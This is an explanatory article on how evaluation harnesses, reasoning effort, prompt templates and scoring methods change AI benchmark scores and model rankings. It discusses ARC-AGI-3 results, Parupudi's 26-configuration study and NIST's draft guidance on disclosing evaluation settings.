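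According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses and announced it would report both results from then on, clearly labeled.

The two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

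A shared harness is useful for measuring progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. But the Standard harness has also changed, because ARC Prize reworded its prompt around the time of Claude Opus 4.8 to explicitly invite models to carry information forward.

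The same interface can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, so discarding that reasoning removes information they normally rely on. The Decoder also raises the question of whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Claude's interface already had.

The Standard harness also makes comparisons with people harder. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and AI as similarly as it can, so that no test-taker has extra information. But a person who works out a rule on one move normally remembers it on the next without writing it down. The Provider Adapter is closer to those conditions, although a computer's stored record is not the same as human memory.

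The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to someone who plans to use a model through ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because those products keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations. A developer whose software stores only the visible replies would learn more from the Standard harness. OpenAI also recommends settings like the Provider Adapter's for comparing models. It has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results confirm that the settings affect the score.

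### One model at six effort levels

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it replies, is today's version of the choice between answer-only and chain-of-thought prompting. Testers used to make that choice in the prompt. With GPT-6 Astra, they can choose one of six levels, from "none" to "max". ARC Prize tested every level with both harnesses:

| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Score gap |
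|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45.2 points on the Standard harness but by only 3.2 with the Provider Adapter. The harness mattered more than effort for this model. The Next Web points out that GPT-6 Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort and the Standard harness.

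The results at "none" also suggest that discarded reasoning is only part of the problem. At that level there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from another difference between the setups, such as summarising old messages instead of dropping them.

On the Standard harness, "low" scored half as much as "none". This may be because a model with no private reasoning stage puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps. At "low", the model may do that thinking in private and lose it after every move. ARC Prize did not test this explanation, and with one run per level, part of the difference may be chance.

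Maximum effort was also the cheapest level with either harness. On many tests, higher effort costs more. Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, measured a cost per task on its own index of $3.76 for Claude Fable 5.1 at max and $2.72 at xhigh. In a game, the number of moves is not fixed, so a model that understands the rules sooner can finish in fewer moves. Each move it avoids saves the cost of processing the grid and the conversation again, and these savings could exceed the cost of the extra reasoning.

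Two models run at the same effort level can also use different amounts of computation. Artificial Analysis found that, at max effort, Claude Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Claude Fable 5.

### Which setting gets the headline

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and connects the points for a model's effort levels, so readers can compare the levels. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead keeps each model's best score on a benchmark across its settings. For GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, that rule would select 62.7%, although a customer using medium effort would get a model that scored 38.6%.

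Testers do not always have results for the highest effort setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a record in July. ARC Prize had little time for testing and ran the model only at high effort. GPT-6 Astra gained 7.9 points on the Standard harness between high and max effort, so Claude Opus 5 might also have scored higher at max.

The highest setting may also be more than most customers need. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, and suggests that anyone considering max should probably switch to a larger model. But Mowshowitz prefers max for editing, where cost and speed matter less. A single best score is more relevant to that kind of use than to a product that has to answer thousands of customers quickly.

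The 12 runs in the GPT-6 Astra table cost $358,503, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Enforcing the limit could change the scores, because the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. After Claude Opus 4.8 also exceeded $10,000, ARC Prize said it would introduce a maximum cost per game. Under such a rule, a model that solves a game slowly might get no further credit once its budget runs out.

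### How much more a custom harness can get

Finding the most a model can do has no obvious stopping point, because somebody may build a better harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games show how much its best known score could rise without any change to the model:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
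| Schema | 95.35% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which was built to make a model work like a physicist. The model writes its current theory of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and corrects the program when the predictions are wrong. It then uses the program to plan its moves. The rules in the program stay available after the reasoning that produced them is gone.

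The scoring method gave Schema an advantage. Zeng and colleagues first ran GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort, then reran at max effort any game on which it had scored below 80, and kept the higher result. As with the private variants on Arena, keeping the better result means chance can raise the score but not lower it. This is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 38.3% to 95.35%.

Schema's other headline result, 98.98%, came from two models. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, and Claude Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus did poorly. The score therefore cannot be used to rank either model against GPT-5.6 Sol.

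Strands Agents reports an even higher score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its open-source harness, and compares this with the official 30.16%. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games for its own tests, so the two scores probably come from different games. The difficulty of the public and semi-private games is hard to compare, because ARC Prize's policy describes the public games as harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%).

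People can also develop a harness on the public games before reporting a score. Zeng and colleagues' result therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can solve those games with the right support, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on games new to both the model and the harness's developers.

ARC Prize also tried a more capable harness, PRO-LONG, which gives a model a closed environment where it can run its own code. For a maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

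Memory was also a theme of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for a paper on a method that gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. Like compaction, this method aims to keep early discoveries usable late in the game, but the full record retains details that a summary may leave out and that later matter.

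### Do harnesses matter as much elsewhere?

Results from other agent tests seem to conflict on how much harnesses matter. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one harness and 55.4% with another. *Harness-Bench* found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between harnesses for nine models and 39.2 points for Qwen. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that changing the harness altered the outcomes of about as many tasks as running the test again did.

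These findings can be compatible, because a change in outcomes is not the same as a change in score. Imagine an agent that passes 50 of 100 tasks:

| | Passes that become failures | Failures that become passes | Outcomes changed | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same harness, run again | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| New harness | 5 | 15 | 20 | 60% |

Both changes alter 20 outcomes, but only the new harness raises the score, so the number of changed outcomes alone doesn't show whether a harness helps. A tester needs to compare the gains with the losses over several runs.

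The example also shows why repeated runs are needed to confirm a gap of 5 to 10 points. If outcomes vary this much with the same harness, a rerun could easily produce 12 gains and 8 losses, which would look like a 4-point improvement. Comparing the best and worst of several harnesses widens the apparent gap further. In a test of this size, chance could plausibly explain some of the smaller gaps, but not one of 39.2 points.

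The harness's effect on the score probably also depends on the type of task. A coding agent's work remains in the files it changes, so even after forgetting its reasoning, it can reread the code or rerun a test. In ARC-AGI-3, the grid shows where things are now, but not the rules the model worked out 50 moves earlier. A harness that loses those rules can make the model start again, while two coding harnesses that both preserve the files may differ only in how efficiently the agent finds what it needs.

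## Twelve models ranked under twenty-six test configurations

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight, instruction-tuned models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations, each a combination of option order, prompt format and scoring method. Google's gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89% depending only on the configuration. Four of the models ranked first under at least one configuration.

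The models have 3 to 70 billion parameters and belong to Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral AI's Mixtral series. The questions all have four options and come from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Parupudi used greedy decoding and no solved examples throughout.

In 24 of the configurations, which combine four prompt templates with six orders of the options, the model writes its answer. The reply can be at most eight tokens long, and a program searches it for an option's label and marks the question wrong if it finds none. The other two configurations use likelihood scoring with cloze prompts. Parupudi compares the ranking from one reference configuration with all the others. Its prompt lists lettered options in their original order and ends with "Answer with the letter only:".

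| Option labels and end of prompt | Configurations | First place | Winner's score | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. B. C. D., "Answer with the letter only:" | 6 | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 87.3 to 88.6% | 158 to 206 |
| (A) (B) (C) (D), "The correct option is" | 6 | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 81.5 to 82.5% | 187 to 240 |
| 1. 2. 3. 4., "Answer (1-4):" | 6 | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60.1 to 62.8% | 91 to 292 |
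| A) B) C) D), "Your choice:" | 6 | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74.2 to 75.4% | 7 to 27 |
| No options shown, likelihood scoring | 2 | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 60.5 to 61.0% | 1 and 3 |

Two models therefore take 24 of the 26 first places. The other two each win once, one by a single question and the other by three, and Parupudi says that the order between them is not a finding. It is still striking that mixtral-8x7b competes for first place under likelihood scoring, because it ranks eleventh under the reference configuration.

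Which model wins depends largely on the template, while the order of the options hardly affects the top score. With plain letters, gemma4-31b's score varies by little more than a point across the six orders. In one configuration with digits, the runner-up scored 52.5%, so gemma4-31b scored no more than that. Its score can therefore drop 36 points even without a switch to likelihood scoring.

### Labels or instructions?

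Parupudi describes the plain-letter and digit templates as a matched pair that differ in their labels, but according to the paper's appendix, their endings differ too. The letter prompt asks for the letter alone, while the digit prompt ends with "Answer (1-4):". A model that starts with a sentence may run out of tokens before it gives the digit, and the program then marks a correct answer wrong.

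The program can also credit an answer that the model did not give. It converts each reply to capitals before looking for a letter from A to D, so the word "a" in "This is a" can count as option A. The published records include the number of unreadable replies for each question, but Parupudi leaves separating these from wrong answers to future work. Until someone does this, the switch from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b may reflect how the models format a short reply more than what they know.

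Under the reference configuration, ten of the 12 models score within about 1.5 points of their own highest score. Parupudi calls all 26 configurations defensible, and people do use such prompts, but some configurations measure what these models know better than others.

### How a lead divides into robust and fragile questions

A question is robust for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and fragile otherwise. Parupudi uses this division to ask which questions produce the gap between two neighbouring models in the reference ranking.

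Here is an invented example with 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right under the reference configuration, and model B gets 74:

| Questions | Number | A correct | B correct | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust for both models | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Fragile for at least one model | 90 | 73 | 68 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 74 | 6 |

Fragile questions account for five of the six questions in A's lead, so the fragile share of the gap is 83%.

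In the real ranking, ten of the 11 neighbouring pairs have a gap, and the average fragile share is 95.7%. On the questions that are robust for both models, five pairs have identical results, four differ on a single question, and in the other two, each model wins on the same number of the questions where they differ. Parupudi calls a pair's order "manufactured" if the models are statistically tied on these robust questions but separated on the full set. All ten pairs with a gap fit this definition.

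The 95.7% is close to what the fragile questions would have accounted for if every question had contributed equally to the gap, because very few questions are robust for both models in a pair. The number of robust questions ranges from 72 to 336, and for the ten pairs with a gap it averages 4.2% of the test. With equal contributions, the fragile questions would have accounted for the other 95.8%.

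Adding the pairs together gives somewhat stronger evidence. The ten gaps total about 1,220 questions. If these were spread evenly, about 53 would be robust questions, but only 4 are. However, the definition of a robust question makes a low number likely, because such a question adds to the gap only if one model gets it right in all 26 configurations and its neighbour gets it wrong in all 26, which is rare for two models of similar ability.

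The division also does not account for how often a result changes. If one model gets a question right under 25 configurations and another under only one, the question is fragile for both, although it favours the first model. A consistent lead can therefore count as manufactured. Llama3.2-3b never outscores mixtral-8x7b, and qwen3-4b outscores qwen3-32b under only one configuration, yet Parupudi's method puts both pairs in the manufactured group with a fragile share of 100%.

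Counting the configurations in which two models change places is more informative. By that measure, some of the reference order is arbitrary. Gemma4-12b leads qwen3-14b by three questions under the reference but trails it under 21 of the 26 configurations. Llama3.1-8b ranks just above mixtral-8x7b in the reference order but trails it under 19 configurations. A typical configuration reverses about 29% of the 66 model pairs.

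Parupudi claims that the robust questions do not establish the order of neighbouring models, not that the models are equally capable. That claim holds, but the paper's stronger statement, that the order "is not in the data", is inconsistent with the pairs that keep their order in almost every configuration.

### The cost of requiring 26 correct answers

Robust accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right under every configuration, is 3.7% for gemma4-31b and no higher than 21.5% for any model. On average, 85% of the answers marked correct under the reference configuration were marked wrong under at least one other.

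These figures depend heavily on the number of configurations. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting a question right under any one configuration, independently of the rest. Its chance of getting the question right under all of them is 74% (0.95⁶) with six configurations and 26% (0.95²⁶) with twenty-six. Real configurations resemble each other, so robust accuracy falls more slowly, but adding a configuration can never raise it.

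A single unsuitable configuration can lower robust accuracy, because robust accuracy cannot exceed the model's worst score. The 31% for gemma4-31b probably comes from likelihood scoring. With the options in their original order, the model answered 41.2% of questions correctly under all four written-answer templates, so it scored at least 41.2% with each. A reader who considers likelihood scoring unsuitable for chat models would drop two configurations, and Parupudi acknowledges that the effect would then be smaller.

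### Does scoring matter most?

Parupudi also changed one feature at a time, keeping the others as in the reference configuration, and counted the questions that a model got right under every setting of that feature. On average, models got 60% of all questions right under every option order tested, 40% under every prompt format and 31% under every scoring method. The average reference score was 75%, so requiring a correct answer under every setting lowers the score by 15 points for option order, 36 for prompt format and 44 for scoring method.

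Scoring had only three settings, while format had four and order had six. Fewer settings give a model fewer chances to fail, so this difference supports Parupudi's conclusion that scoring matters most.

The comparison changes the prompt as well as the scoring, because the reference prompt shows four lettered options and the likelihood prompts show none. Hiding the options can matter a great deal, as it did for Llama 3 70B in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Parupudi's 31% therefore reflects both changes. To isolate the effect of scoring, a tester could keep the lettered prompt and compare the written answer with the most probable letter.

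The average also hides a split between the models. Grouping the paper's results by model gives these percentages:

| Models | Reference score | Right in every order | Right in every format | Right with every scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 75.2 | 59.8 | 39.6 | 31.4 |
| The four Gemma 4 models and qwen3-32b | 80.1 | 67.5 | 39.2 | 18.0 |
| The other seven | 71.7 | 54.3 | 39.9 | 41.0 |

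For seven of the 12 models, format and scoring have about the same effect. The large average effect of scoring comes from the other five. Parupudi's evidence is a reason to report the scoring method, but it doesn't show that scoring generally has a larger effect than format.

### Other checks in the appendix

TruthfulQA questions do not come with four options, so Parupudi listed the correct answer followed by three wrong ones, which makes A always correct under the reference configuration. Ten of the 12 models scored lower with the correct answer first than with it last, although putting it first could favor models that tend to choose the first option. Without TruthfulQA, mixtral-8x7b loses its only first place, leaving three models with at least one, and the average effects of order, format and scoring change little.

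Parupudi then looked at shortened benchmarks, which developers use to save money. These benchmarks often keep the questions that best discriminate between strong and weak models. The 100 most discriminating questions in this test are fragile for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for all questions. But the correlation between discrimination and fragility is only 0.28.

Shortening the test also increased the number of models that could come first, from four on the full test to an average of 5.1 on random sets of 100 questions and 5.7 on sets of the most discriminating questions. Most of the increase therefore comes from having fewer questions. The most discriminating set is not clearly defined, because 102 questions tied for its last 64 places, so Parupudi averaged over 200 random ways of breaking the tie.

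The change of winner between templates withstands these checks better than any other finding. It does not depend on the likelihood configurations, and the leads with plain letters and with digits are far too large for a few questions to reverse.

### Eight places on MMLU

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that small changes could reorder a leaderboard. The researchers tested 11 models, including versions of Llama 2, Yi and Mistral, mainly on MMLU. Models moved by up to eight places when the researchers replaced the answer letters with rare symbols, put every correct answer in the same position or switched to cloze scoring.

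Some of these changes were less ordinary than Parupudi's. Few testers would label answer options with a section sign and a Cyrillic letter, or make B the correct answer to every question. Such tests reveal a model's biases, but a change in rank under them is weaker evidence about the leaderboards people use.

Shuffling the options is a fairer test, because their original order is usually arbitrary. Alzahrani and colleagues tried it on three MMLU subjects after checking that no option referred to another by its letter. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth, while the chat version of Llama 2 13B gained 6.0 points. Based on the accuracies in the paper, 12 of the 55 model pairs changed order. The three subjects have only 300 questions in total, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

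Parupudi's results suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to order. Requiring a correct answer in all six orders lowered gemma4-31b's score from 88.0% to 80.3% and llama3.2-3b's from 54.7% to 29.4%. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that rankings changed most among small and medium-sized models. They say Yi-6B may have adapted too closely to the benchmark's style, but they could not check this because its training data is not public.

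Their design separates scoring from format better than Parupudi's does. Besides cloze scoring, it includes two methods that show the model all the options. Symbol scoring compares the options' letters, and hybrid scoring compares their text, corrected for length. The two methods use identical prompts, so any difference between their scores must come from the scoring. Alzahrani and colleagues see advantages in the hybrid method, but it resembles the one in the old EleutherAI harness, which gave LLaMA-65B an MMLU score 15 points below those from other implementations. Results from a suite that adopted it would therefore not be comparable with scores based on letters.

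### One standard, many prompts or a range

A fixed standard specifies the set-up before anyone sees the results. OLMES, proposed by Gu and colleagues, specifies details such as the length correction for each benchmark. Two teams that follow the same standard should get nearly the same score for the same model, and neither can choose the prompt that favours its own model. But the ranking can still change under other prompts. If Parupudi's plain-letter template were the standard, gemma4-31b would lead by at least 4 points, whereas qwen3-14b would lead under the digit template.

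A standard can also fix some parts of a test and leave others open. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model in a comparison. Prompts may differ when the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about its ability. Evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without that record, readers can't tell whether a tester tried 20 prompts on one model and only one on another.

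Another remedy is to average over many prompts. Parupudi cites a 2024 paper by Mizrahi and colleagues, who ran many paraphrased instructions for each task and argued that a single prompt gives one point from a distribution. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording, but the tester still has to choose which prompts to include.

Suppose model A scores 90% with letters and 50% with digits, while model B scores 80% and 62%. With two letter prompts and one digit prompt, A averages 76.7% and B 74.0%. With one letter prompt and two digit prompts, A averages 63.3% and B 68.0%. Weighting Parupudi's configurations equally would strongly favour models that do well with letters, because 18 configurations use letters, six use digits and two have no options.

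Repeated testing is affordable when a reply has at most eight tokens, but it would be much harder to afford for long tasks. The lowest cost that ARC Prize recorded for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was $17,332 per run. At that rate, 26 runs would cost about $450,000.

Parupudi recommends reporting a range together with robust accuracy. A range shows that a model's score is not fixed, but it can hide a consistent difference between two models. Mixtral-8x7b scored between 47.6% and 66.1%, and llama3.2-3b between 39.5% and 60.8%. These ranges overlap widely, but llama3.2-3b never scored higher than Mixtral-8x7b under the same configuration. A suite that publishes ranges should therefore also include how often each model beat the other in these matched comparisons.

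Such a range differs from a confidence interval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide, AI 800-3, in February 2026. According to NIST's *New Report*, the guide distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, which is less certain. For gemma4-31b's reference score of 88%, the usual 95% interval for similar questions is about 1 point either way. That interval is calculated for a fixed set-up, so it doesn't account for the 58-point spread across configurations.

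### NIST's draft rules on disclosure

On January 30, 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to running and reporting benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. They cover choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

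Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes many of the draft's practices. On disclosure, they ask evaluators to:

- document the settings of the test, which include the prompt format and the number of attempts at each question
- state the uncertainty in the results
- share details and data from the evaluation, and consider publishing results for each question as well as averages
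- release transcripts, which the draft treats as an emerging practice
- qualify their claims about what the results mean

The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out variation due to prompt format. Parupudi's test has this problem, because a narrow confidence interval would have hidden a very wide range.

The Princeton researchers wanted the guide to go further. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents could fail when the same request was worded differently. They recommended running every task several times and varying the wording systematically. The draft presents the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers consider repeated attempts a basic requirement. An average of 70% could mean that a model always fails the same 30% of tasks or that it fails unpredictably, and a company would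 have to handle the two cases differently.

In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society organisations ask for tests of discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment. Full disclosure would not help a housing agency if the benchmark never tested whether a model steers people towards certain neighbourhoods because of their race. When the alliance ran its own test of housing recommendations, people checking the raw data found faulty prompt templates that automatic scoring had missed. The organisations also ask for a plan in case a company withdraws the model used as the judge.

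The comment period closed on March 31, 2026. AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The international network's July guidance links to the initial version, and the list of updates on NIST's website includes no final version.

Evaluators can disclose all their settings without publishing every question. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post from ISED, recommends reporting the model version, temperature and prompts, the exact scoring method, confidence intervals and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends reporting the version and prompt of any language model used for grading. But it advises holding back part of the test set, because developers may train later models on published questions. Outsiders can then check the method on the public part, but they have to trust the evaluator's results on the rest.

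Parupudi's release includes more than most developers publish. It has a right-or-wrong result for every model, question and configuration, so anyone can remove the likelihood configurations and recalculate the rankings. It does not include the models' replies, so a reader would have to run gemma4-31b again to find out whether it chose the wrong digit or ran out of tokens before writing one.
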